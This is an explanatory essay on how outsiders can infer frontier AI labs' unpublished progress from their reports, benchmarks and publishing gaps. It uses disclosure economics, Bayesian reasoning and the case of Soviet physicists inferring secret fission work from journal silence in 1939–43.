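# What Frontier AI Labs' Publications Still Reveal About Their Internal Progress

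## How a paper, or the absence of one, becomes evidence

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They keep most of their work private, including failed experiments, models that staff use months before public release, and how fast the work is going. Rivals, governments, investors and academic researchers who want to know how advanced each lab is have to judge from what it publishes and what it doesn't. Until a few years ago, labs mostly published scientific papers. They now publish less of their important work that way, and outsiders rely on other kinds of documents, where labs have more control over what to include.

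### Who decides what goes in

A paper sets out a method or finding, ideally in enough detail for other researchers to repeat it. The company decides whether and when its researchers may submit a paper, so journal or conference referees can ask for missing details only about work the company has agreed to show them. A technical report is a lab's own account of a model. It comes out with the model, usually without peer review, so no referee can insist that the lab describe the training data or method. A system card also accompanies a model and lists the abilities and risks the lab tested for and the safeguards it added. In periodic risk reports, a lab argues how dangerous its models are, including those that only its own staff use. Everything else is an announcement, such as a launch post, an executive's remark or a single chart, and has no expected contents.

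Labs write many of the rules for these safety documents themselves. For major deployments, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, commits the company to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category it tracks and its reasons for going ahead. The same passage, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, lets OpenAI redact or summarise the results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, criticises voluntary commitments of this kind for letting labs define what safety means, test themselves against their own definition and then interpret the results. Laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act now compel some disclosure, but the labs still draft the text.

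A lab that invites in outside assessors may still control much of what the public learns. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists four levels of openness about the findings of assessors who work inside a lab: no public information, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. One version of the contract would let the lab block publication of the findings, as long as the public still learns the purpose and dates of the visit.

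### From an internal result to an outsider's belief

Suppose that in March a team at a lab finds a way to train a model of a given quality with half the computing power. The team has tried the method only on small models, so the result may be less certain than it will later look in print. If the lab decides to publish, writing and internal review delay the paper, as may an embargo, a fixed period during which the lab holds back a finished paper. The lab also chooses what to include. It might report the saving but omit the method, or describe the method but not how well it works at full scale. If the paper comes out in, say, November, an outsider will use it to form a belief about the lab as it was in March.

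A reader who overlooks the steps between a result and its publication will mistake the document for the result. The choice of what to include is the easiest step to overlook, because every statement in the document can be true. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a version of this problem, in which a salesman has many facts about a product and a buyer can take in only a few. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and a sensible buyer assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. When a launch post gives results from eight tests, picked from the several dozen that the lab ran, the same assumption applies to the rest.

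### What a silent year is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that an observation should produce. It is simplest in odds:

*odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Say an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has a certain training method, which is odds of 1 to 1. A lab that has the method publishes it within a year with probability 0.8, and a lab without it never does. If the year passes with no paper, the likelihood ratio is 0.2, because the probability of seeing no paper is 0.2 if the lab has the method and 1 if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.2 to 1, so the outsider's belief falls to 0.2/1.2, or about 17%.

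Now suppose the lab is secretive and publishes such a method with probability 0.1. If it has the method, the probability of silence is 0.9, so the odds fall only to 0.9 to 1. The outsider's belief that the lab has the method ends at about 47%, which means they have learned almost nothing from a year of silence. The table, which assumes the same chance of publication each year, shows that a second silent year helps only with the open lab.

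| Chance per year that a lab with the method publishes it | Belief after one silent year | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 45% |

An argument from silence, which infers something from the absence of an expected publication, is therefore only as good as the estimate in the left-hand column. Outsiders usually base that estimate on a lab's track record, which can be out of date. Someone who still assumes a lab's old openness of 0.8 when the true figure has dropped to 0.1 will lower their probability to 17% when it should be 47%. Someone who thinks the two openness figures are equally likely should arrive at about 35%.

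A published paper is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If labs never publish methods they don't have, a paper describing a method proves that the lab had it by the time of writing, though the lab may have had it for years before that.

Silence can also strengthen a belief when papers in a field used to arrive steadily and then stop. Suppose an observer initially gives a 10% chance that work on some topic has gone secret. Secrecy would stop the papers with probability 0.9, while ordinary causes, such as a loss of interest or funding, would stop them so abruptly with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05, or 18, so the odds of secrecy rise from 1:9 to 2:1, and its probability rises from 10% to 67%. Soviet physicists reasoned along these lines when articles on nuclear fission disappeared from Western journals during the Second World War.

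The inference depends heavily on the second probability, that ordinary causes would have stopped the papers. If it is 0.45, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the belief reaches only 18%. A broad embargo like Google DeepMind's counts as an ordinary cause because it delays routine papers along with important ones. Ordinary causes are a less likely explanation when a lab stops publishing on one topic but continues on neighbouring ones.

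### Benchmarks, the capabilities index and the stages of training

To estimate how much progress a lab might have made without publishing it, outsiders need a way to measure progress. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Labs quote benchmark scores in most of their documents, and outsiders can often rerun the tests once a model is on sale. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the score can no longer show improvement.

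Epoch AI's remedy is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. It uses item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. From the available results, Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. In the usual form of the theory, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores about half marks, and a separate parameter for each benchmark sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model can therefore have an ECI score without being tested on every benchmark, though Epoch AI requires results from at least four.

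On this scale, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) at 126, its GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 162. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from about 159 to 166, so a gap of a point or two between rival models means little. Epoch also concedes that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, which inflates the index. Here the index is mainly useful for tracking trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents the method partly as a way to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, such as might follow if AI systems took over much of AI research.

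Anthropic has adapted the index (ECI) for its own use, and its version (AECI) is easy to confuse with the original. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It overlaps too little with public data for its scores to be compared directly with Epoch's. Outsiders can measure the slope of an AECI curve, but they cannot rerun most of the tests behind it.

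Benchmarks measure the finished model, which is trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next piece of it. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If that probability is always a quarter, the loss is 1.39, and if it is always a half, the loss is 0.69. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure marks the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

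The second stage became more important with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A lab can improve at one stage without improving at the other, and a pretraining loss curve covers only the first stage.

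### What a delay hides

Publication lag is the time between a lab obtaining a result and outsiders being able to read about it. The progress it hides is the lag multiplied by the lab's current rate of progress. At a steady rate, a six-month lag hides six months of progress, and an outsider who knows the lag can add it back. If the lab's rate has doubled, the same lag hides twelve months of progress at the old rate, and an outsider who corrects for the lag using the old rate will still miss half of it.

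A six-month publication lag hides 3 ECI points of progress when the pace is 6 points a year, and 7 points when it is 14 a year. At the slower pace, 7 points would take 14 months. The lag therefore matters most when progress speeds up, which is when outsiders would most like to know what is going on. For the first six months after an acceleration, every result they read about dates from before it.

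A growing lag is worse, because it makes a lab's progress look slower than it is. Suppose a lab's lag grows from three months to nine over a year. At the start of the year, outsiders can read about work done up to three months earlier. At the end, they can read about work done up to the end of the year's third month. They have seen only six months of results in twelve months, so a lab making steady progress appears to have slowed by half. If the lab had doubled its pace on the first day of the year, outsiders would have seen three months of work at the old pace and three at the new, which equals nine months of work at the old pace. They would conclude that the lab had slowed by a quarter.

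The index has this problem too, because it dates each model by its release. If staff have used a model since January and customers since July, the index counts it as July's progress.

### The unravelling argument

The economics of disclosure offers a respectable argument that outsiders need not worry much about any of this, because a lab with good results will always find it worthwhile to reveal them. Milgrom and Sanford Grossman developed the argument in separate work.

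*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of boxes of apples. A box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller may be vague or say nothing but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer can conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and prints the true number.

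*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, illustrates the logic with students who may show or hide their grades. Their averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students above 3.8 show theirs. The rest average 2.9, so an employer will treat a silent student as a 2.9, and everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by showing their grades. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, so the upper half of that group gains by disclosing too. This repeats until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. If it applied to labs, an outsider could infer that a silent lab had nothing to show.

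It requires that disclosure have no downside for the sender, that the audience can check what the sender discloses, and that the audience knows the sender has the information. None of these conditions fully holds for labs.

Checking claims about a model is the least of the difficulties if the model is on public sale. Grossman contrasts a statement that a box holds ten oranges, which anyone can verify by opening it, with a promise that the product will make the buyer happy. A benchmark score for a released model is close to the first kind of claim. A lab's estimate of how much its own researchers have sped up is closer to the second, since nobody outside the lab can verify it.

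Cost is a bigger obstacle. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia modeled the case where disclosure is costly, for instance because competitors learn from it. If showing a transcript costs every student 0.3 grade points in Smith's version of the model, students below 2.6 stay silent, and employers treat them as 2.3 students, which is their average. The cutoff is 2.6 because a student with exactly that grade gets 2.3 either way. At a cost of 1.0 or more, nobody discloses. Silence is still bad news in this model, but it no longer implies the worst case. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) argues that full disclosure can survive moderate costs if disastrous outcomes are common enough, because senders will accept the cost to avoid being suspected of a disaster.

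The other obstacle is that outsiders do not know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not harm their firms' future earnings. In Dye's model, some managers have no news and cannot prove it, so outsiders cannot tell them apart from managers who are withholding bad news. If half of students have not yet received a transcript, Smith's equations imply that those with a GPA below about 2.83 stay silent. Employers then treat every silent student as a 2.83, although those withholding a transcript average only 2.41. If the chance of a missing transcript is one in ten, the cut-off drops to 2.48.

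*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies a common thread in the models that followed Dye's: unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove a lack of it. Labs fit these conditions rather well. Outsiders seldom know whether a lab has tried a given idea, let alone whether it worked, and a lab with no secret method cannot prove that it has none.

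### When the best results are the ones that stay hidden

In the examples with grades, the silent students are always the weaker ones. That depends on everyone having the same amount to lose by disclosing. A lab probably has more to lose by publishing a more valuable result, since rivals gain more from copying a better idea. According to Smith, a firm has every reason to publish good news that discourages its competitors, but tends to withhold good news that shows them where to invest. Smith also cites a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer with equilibria in which firms disclose only middling news, because the worst would embarrass them and the best would attract competition. A lab's silence could therefore mean either failure or a result too good to share, and outsiders can't tell which from the silence alone.

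The age of information also affects whether it is disclosed. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), senders pay to certify information while it is fresh and stay silent once it is stale. A lab has a motive to do the reverse, withholding a method while rivals can still use it and publishing it once it is stale.

Labs publish unflattering information, including test failures that no outsider could have discovered. The simple models do not easily explain this. Smith notes that company managers also disclose bad news more often than the theory predicts, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit. AI labs could have either motive, but neither gives them a reason to reveal a valuable method.

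There is some evidence that rivals react to news of progress. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The evidence is less clear in a second case, from April 2026, when Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", but, as Ding acknowledges, public records do not establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule.

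Ding models a lab that has found proof of a dangerous capability in its own system and can warn the public. A warning helps defenders, but it also suggests to a rival that the lab is ahead, and the rival may speed up. Advanced labs lose most when a rival speeds up, so they warn less often. In Ding's worked example, 70% of the labs that hold such proof are advanced. About 18% of the advanced labs issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others, so a rival that hears a warning should lower its estimate of the chance that the lab is advanced from 70% to 60%. The rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. Ding chose the inputs for illustration, so the percentages are not estimates of how real labs behave.

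The same inputs can be used to work out what a lab's silence implies. An observer who knows that a lab has proof of danger, and hears no warning, should raise the probability that the lab is advanced from 70% to about 73%. An observer who doesn't know whether the lab found anything should lower it from 22% to about 20%. The second observer starts at 22% because most labs in the example have no such proof, and few of those are advanced. Both observers reason correctly, but their estimates move in opposite directions because only the first knows that the lab had something to report.

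## Soviet physicists and the silence on fission, 1939 to 1943

In April 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a 29-year-old Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, wrote to Stalin urging him to restart nuclear research. Foreign journals had stopped printing papers on uranium, and Flyorov correctly concluded that other countries were secretly working on an atomic bomb. This silence was easier to interpret than most because the physicists had published their results for more than a year before it began, so Flyorov knew they had something to report.

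Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus in two. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered at the end of 1938 that neutrons could split uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained how. Each split releases energy. If it also releases neutrons, and enough of them split further nuclei, a chain reaction follows, which might run slowly in a power station or all at once in a bomb. Physicists talked about this openly. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) write in *Nuclear Fission* that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, although nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build it.

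### Szilard's campaign, 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the campaign from Szilard's papers and from interviews. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In January 1939 he told Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, about his worries, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men considered themselves cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for it.

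At about this time a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris to a visiting physicist that read "Joliot's experiments secret". Frédéric Joliot led a leading nuclear physics group, and Szilard concluded that it was working on fission because he could think of no other experiment important enough for Joliot to hide. The group was working on fission by the time Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February. But Joliot had started only in late January, after the visitor left Paris, and Weart could not establish what the telegram was about, so it may have had nothing to do with fission.

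His letter warned of bombs and promised a cable if the New York physicists agreed on any restrictions, but weeks passed without one. In March Joliot and two colleagues, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi's and Szilard's groups had found the same thing independently and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold the papers back.

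When the French report reached New York, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. He also thought Columbia could force Joliot to keep his results secret too, because if the Americans stayed silent, they would know the French results while the French would not know theirs.

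On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a proposal. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among physicists in America, England, France and Denmark. The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to help, and so did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that the secret could be kept.

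Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group feared that if it held back, others would take the credit and the French would lose funding for nuclear power. The group also did not believe that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact backed, as far as they knew, by only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also cited an American news release that seemed to have already revealed the secret, though it described an experiment on a different and harmless effect. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

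### The American papers stop, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld work on fission and anything else of possible military interest. The United States was neutral, and its physicists went on publishing almost as before. Szilard and Albert Einstein had prompted the US government to set up a uranium committee, but the committee did very little. When Szilard pressed it about secrecy in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

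Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* in February to hold a paper in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, and they found that carbon absorbs hardly any. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, sided with Szilard. In May Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb.

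On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, reporting the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. They had not seen the connection with fission, but other physicists had, and protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, the new chairman of a small National Research Council subcommittee on uranium publications, asked journal editors on his own initiative to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by post, let the innocuous ones through and held the others, which Breit hoped to publish eventually under their original dates. Within a few weeks, Weart writes, he had imposed total censorship on American fission research, with no government participation.

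British physicists were setting papers aside too. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) quotes a November 1940 letter in which Blackett enclosed four short papers on fission that were too secret to publish. He admitted he had forgotten about them for some months. The papers went unpublished for about 66 years.

### Flyorov's letters

Soviet physicists were still publishing. In 1940 Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, working in Leningrad under Igor Kurchatov, found that uranium nuclei occasionally split spontaneously, without a neutron to set them off. Kurchatov insisted on a control experiment. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) describes how the two men ran it at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays as the cause.

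Flyorov and Petrzhak also reported the discovery in the *Physical Review*, and no American group responded. Ptak, a bookseller who blogs about old scientific papers, quotes a claim that this silence helped to convince Soviet physicists that the Americans were developing a bomb. By itself, the silence would have been poor evidence, because checking the result took extremely sensitive equipment and, as Ptak points out, the Soviet pact with Hitler gave Americans another reason not to reply.

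Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Flyorov volunteered for the army, which trained him to service aircraft, but he kept lobbying for fission research. In December he travelled to Kazan, where the Academy of Sciences had been evacuated, and gave a talk on chain reactions driven by fast neutrons, but it led to no decision. According to *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopedia biography, he followed the literature on uranium in his spare moments in the army and noticed that articles which had appeared regularly before the war had vanished. He wrote about his suspicions to Kurchatov, to Stalin and to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defence Committee, the body that ran the Soviet war effort.

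Historians can be more confident of the outline of Flyorov's argument than of the wording of his letters. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* ("Participation in the USSR's Atomic Project"), say it is still unclear what happened to the originals he sent to the government, although one letter certainly reached Kaftanov. The physicist German Goncharov, who worked in the Soviet weapons programme, published an article in 2000 about distorted versions of the letters that had got into print.

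### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. Before the silence, physicists outside the Soviet Union published on uranium at a high rate.
2. They stopped abruptly.
3. The people who had written the earlier papers no longer appeared as authors on the subject.
4. Secret work on a bomb explained this better than anything else did.

Papers on fission were frequent before the silence. In March 1939 alone, two groups at Columbia and one in Paris established that fission releases neutrons. Soviet physicists knew this literature well. Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, who worked out the theory of chain reactions in uranium, published a review that cited nearly all the main papers by every prominent nuclear physicist. American physicists had only about a year and a half between the discovery of fission and Breit's committee, but enough papers appeared in that time for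 a gap to be noticeable.

Publication stopped more abruptly in some countries than in others. The British, French and German papers stopped in the autumn of 1939, and the American ones in the summer of 1940. The American stop was more informative because it took only weeks and the United States had until then been publishing most freely. Accounts differ on how wide a gap Flyorov saw. The encyclopedia biography mentions missing articles on uranium, whereas Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995, refers to nuclear physics as a whole. A gap confined to uranium would be better evidence of secrecy, as it would be if a lab went quiet on only one topic.

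The premise about authors is true but weak. Anyone who had read the *Physical Review* in 1939 would have known to look for Fermi, Anderson and Szilard, and by the summer of 1940 all three had withheld work on fission. But an author who stops publishing may be doing secret research on the same subject or may have left it. A watch list drawn from Zeldovich and Khariton's review would also have missed the two physicists who were soon to lead the American and Soviet projects. Dyakov and Gurevich point out that the review, though thorough, cited neither Robert Oppenheimer nor Kurchatov.

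The most obvious rival explanation was that the war had scattered the physicists. Flyorov had good reason to take it seriously, since it had happened to him. Kurchatov spent the late summer and autumn of 1941 on the Black Sea, demagnetising ships so that they would not set off magnetic mines, and his team had treated more than 50 by the end of October. Soviet research on fission had practically ceased. An American who noticed in early 1942 that Soviet physicists had gone quiet about uranium, and who reasoned as Flyorov did, would have wrongly concluded that Stalin had a secret bomb programme.

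The scattering explanation doesn't fit the dates in the United States, where papers on fission stopped in the summer of 1940, more than a year before the country entered the war in December 1941. The censorship also began with uranium, the only subject Breit's committee dealt with, so a reader could compare the missing subject with others that were still in print. That comparison later became harder. In an undated wartime item, TIME reported that scientific publications in general had come under "voluntary censorship", and that so little new non-secret research remained that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. The best evidence for Flyorov's conclusion was therefore in the back issues from late 1940 and 1941. In Britain and Germany, the stop coincided with the outbreak of war and covered many subjects, so it was much weaker evidence.

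If physicists had lost interest because a chain reaction had turned out to be impossible, they would have had little reason to hide the result, and at least one of the groups working on the question would probably have published it.

The weakest step is inferring a bomb project from secrecy. In the summer of 1940 American physicists were withholding papers because they feared what Germany might do with them, and their government had barely begun to take an interest. Kovalchuk and colleagues date the Manhattan Project to that summer, but the army did not take over the work under that name until 1942. A Soviet reader who noticed the missing papers at the end of 1940 would have been right to infer secrecy but wrong to infer a large weapons project. The second inference would have been correct in April 1942, since according to Dyakov and Gurevich, Oppenheimer was by the end of 1941 leading the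 theoretical group of a special commission on how to build a bomb. But a reader could not have detected that change from the missing papers alone.

### 1940 or 1942

Some accounts date the Soviet realisation to 1940, as the claim Ptak quotes implies. Others date it to 1942, including Peierls's review and the popular version of the story, which Scientific Russia retells in *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("In 1913 the Russian physicist Georgy Flyorov was born"). The 1940 date fits the silence itself, while 1942 fits when somebody drew a conclusion from it.

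Dyakov and Gurevich write that open publications on uranium disappeared from the middle of 1940, and Kovalchuk and colleagues say from the end of that year. Both dates fit the work of Breit's committee, which began in June, because papers already at the printer and those it judged harmless could have kept appearing for some months.

Soviet documents from the following months give no sign that anyone had understood. In February 1941 Victor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, asked the defence commissar for a special uranium laboratory (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). He predicted that uranium could serve as an explosive of unheard-of power, and based the case on the results of numerous studies, most of them foreign. He did not mention that the foreigners had stopped publishing. This is an argument from silence too, but a fairly strong one, since he was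 trying to alarm the commissar and mentioning it would have helped his case. Two months later the Radium Institute (1941), which the military had asked to assess proposals by Maslov and his colleagues, called the practical use of nuclear energy "a more or less distant prospect".

Zeldovich and Khariton published the first part of another review of fission in 1941. They also sent the journal the second part, which correctly estimated the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain an explosive chain reaction, but it did not appear until 1983. Their submission also suggests that they did not believe their rivals were hiding a weapons project, since they would hardly have offered such a figure to an open journal if they had.

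Flyorov himself noticed the silence later. His Kazan talk in December 1941 was about the physics of fast neutrons. Peierls, following Holloway, writes that Flyorov discovered that the papers were missing after he had failed to convince his colleagues and the officials he approached, and before his April letter to Stalin. The encyclopedia biography dates his series of letters to 1941 and 1942, which allows for a slightly earlier discovery. He therefore most likely noticed in the winter of 1941–42 or early spring, about a year and a half after the American papers stopped. By then he already wanted a Soviet programme, so he was hardly a neutral reader of the journals and might have found even an innocent gap significant.

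Scientific Russia also states that Flyorov was recalled from the front in 1943, after spies had confirmed his suspicion. Dyakov and Gurevich give exact dates that rule this out. A government commission ordered the recall of Flyorov and other physicists on 5 June 1942, and he was back on his old institute's staff from 20 August.

### The letter and the spies

When Flyorov wrote to Stalin, the Soviet government already had much better evidence than his. By October 1941 its intelligence service had obtained one of two reports by the Maud Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government. The committee had found that a bomb was feasible and recommended expanding the work. According to Holloway, the source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the spies recruited at Cambridge. Peierls, who had shown with Frisch in 1940 that a bomb needed only an obtainable amount of the rare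 isotope uranium-235, doubted that Flyorov's letter alone would have made a difference.

Other historians also credit spies with a major role. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's new interest in its nuclear physicists to secret reports about British and American efforts. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, credits both scientists and intelligence reports with prodding Stalin into starting a small programme, in its summary of a later letter from Kurchatov to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police. Kovalchuk and colleagues similarly write that the leadership listened to scientists whose opinions intelligence supported.

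The strongest testimony for Flyorov comes from Kaftanov, who recalled the letters as one of the essential factors in the decision. But Kaftanov published these recollections in 1985, more than forty years later, and he had a personal stake in the story because he had received one of the letters and later helped supervise the project. Many of the other witnesses had a stake too. In 1996, Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* described a "bitter dispute" in Russia over how much the bomb owed to scientists and how much to spies. He wrote that the underlying question was whether Russia could do original work or was condemned to borrow from the West.

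The timing gives a little support to the view that Flyorov's letter to Stalin influenced the government. The government had the Maud report for about half a year without restarting research, then took its first decisions in May 1942, the month after the letter. However, it had spent much of that half-year defending Moscow, and the timing alone does not show that the letter led to the decisions.

A better reason why Flyorov's letter should have counted is that its evidence was independent of the spies. Beria suspected that the material from England was disinformation. A foreign service could plant a forged report, but it could hardly fake the absence of fission papers from American journals without getting a whole field of physicists to stop publishing. The letter could therefore have reassured someone who distrusted the spies, though this does not prove that Stalin or Beria used it that way.

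Espionage would probably have restarted the work without Flyorov, though perhaps later, while his letters alone probably would not have. The letters did give officials an argument for a programme from someone who understood the physics, which was useful when Stalin's government was consulting scientists without telling them what its spies had found.

On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. Kurchatov became the scientific leader, and in April 1943 the Academy founded Laboratory No. 2, where Flyorov joined him. The laboratory started with 20 kilograms of uranium and two lathes, and a year later it still had only about 100 staff.

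### What the silence could not reveal

At best, the missing papers showed that a secret programme existed, but not how anyone planned to build a bomb. At a conference in Moscow in November 1940, Kurchatov had described two possible routes to a chain reaction. One used ordinary uranium with heavy water, which is scarce and contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen. The other used uranium enriched in uranium-235, mixed with ordinary water or possibly with carbon, if carbon absorbed few enough neutrons. Fermi and Anderson had measured that absorption in the spring and kept the result secret. German physicists measured it themselves later in 1940, got a figure that was much too high, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Flyorov could suspect from the gap in the journals that the Americans knew something important about uranium, but he could not learn from it that carbon,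 in the form of graphite, would work.

Soviet intelligence helped Kurchatov with such questions. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that this help shortened the Soviet project by about a year, although Kurchatov's team had to check the stolen results. Laboratory No. 2 still began by investigating three kinds of reactor in parallel, one with ordinary water, one with graphite and one with heavy water.

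Silence also does not show how large a research effort is or how far it has progressed. Physicists in four countries stopped publishing on fission within about two years of one another, for different reasons and with different results.

| Country | When fission papers stopped | What was happening instead |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Autumn 1939 | Research that led to the Maud report |
| Germany | Autumn 1939 | An official programme that began to stall in 1942 |
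| United States | Summer 1940 | Self-censorship at first, then a bomb programme |
| Soviet Union | 1941 | War work, with no bomb programme until late 1942 |

A reader with only the journals could not have told the German programme, which failed, from the American one, which succeeded.

### When such an inference works

Flyorov could draw a sound conclusion from missing papers because physicists had previously published openly on fission. If Joliot had agreed to Szilard's 1939 campaign for secrecy, papers would have stopped only a few months after fission was discovered, before anyone knew the normal rate of publication. The subject might have looked like one that had briefly excited physicists and then disappointed them. Because the campaign failed, physicists kept publishing, which made the second attempt at secrecy easy to notice.

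The silence was also easier to interpret because only a handful of laboratories could do the key experiments, and Soviet physicists knew them by name. When those laboratories all stopped reporting on the same subject, it was hard to believe that each had decided to independently. In a field with thousands of authors, one author's silence would be harder to notice and easier to explain.

Finally, American publication on fission stopped suddenly and in every group, while the country was at peace. Flyorov therefore had a specific date to explain, and the ordinary explanations did not fit it, which keeps the probability of an innocent silence low in the odds calculation. A slow decline, such as the one in AI labs' publications, has no such date, and a reader can attribute it at any point to commercial caution or a change of fashion. Breit could have made his censorship harder to detect by reducing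 the number of fission papers gradually, or by encouraging physicists to keep publishing harmless ones. With German troops overrunning France, he was more concerned with keeping the results secret.

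## Cryptography: discoveries kept out of the open literature, 1970 to 2026

Flyorov could notice that fission papers were missing because physicists had been publishing them. Codemakers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept their research secret from the start, so when they made one of the biggest discoveries in cryptography in the early 1970s, it left no gap in the journals. GCHQ eventually released the dated internal papers, and by then IBM had also admitted keeping another discovery secret. From those dates, we can calculate how many years the secret work was ahead of the open work.

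### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which someone usually had to deliver. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ argued in an internal paper that sharing a key was unnecessary. He had read a wartime report about a telephone scrambler in which the receiver added noise to the line and then subtracted it, so the sender needed no secret. Ellis showed that a similar scheme was possible in principle for written messages, but he had no practical method.

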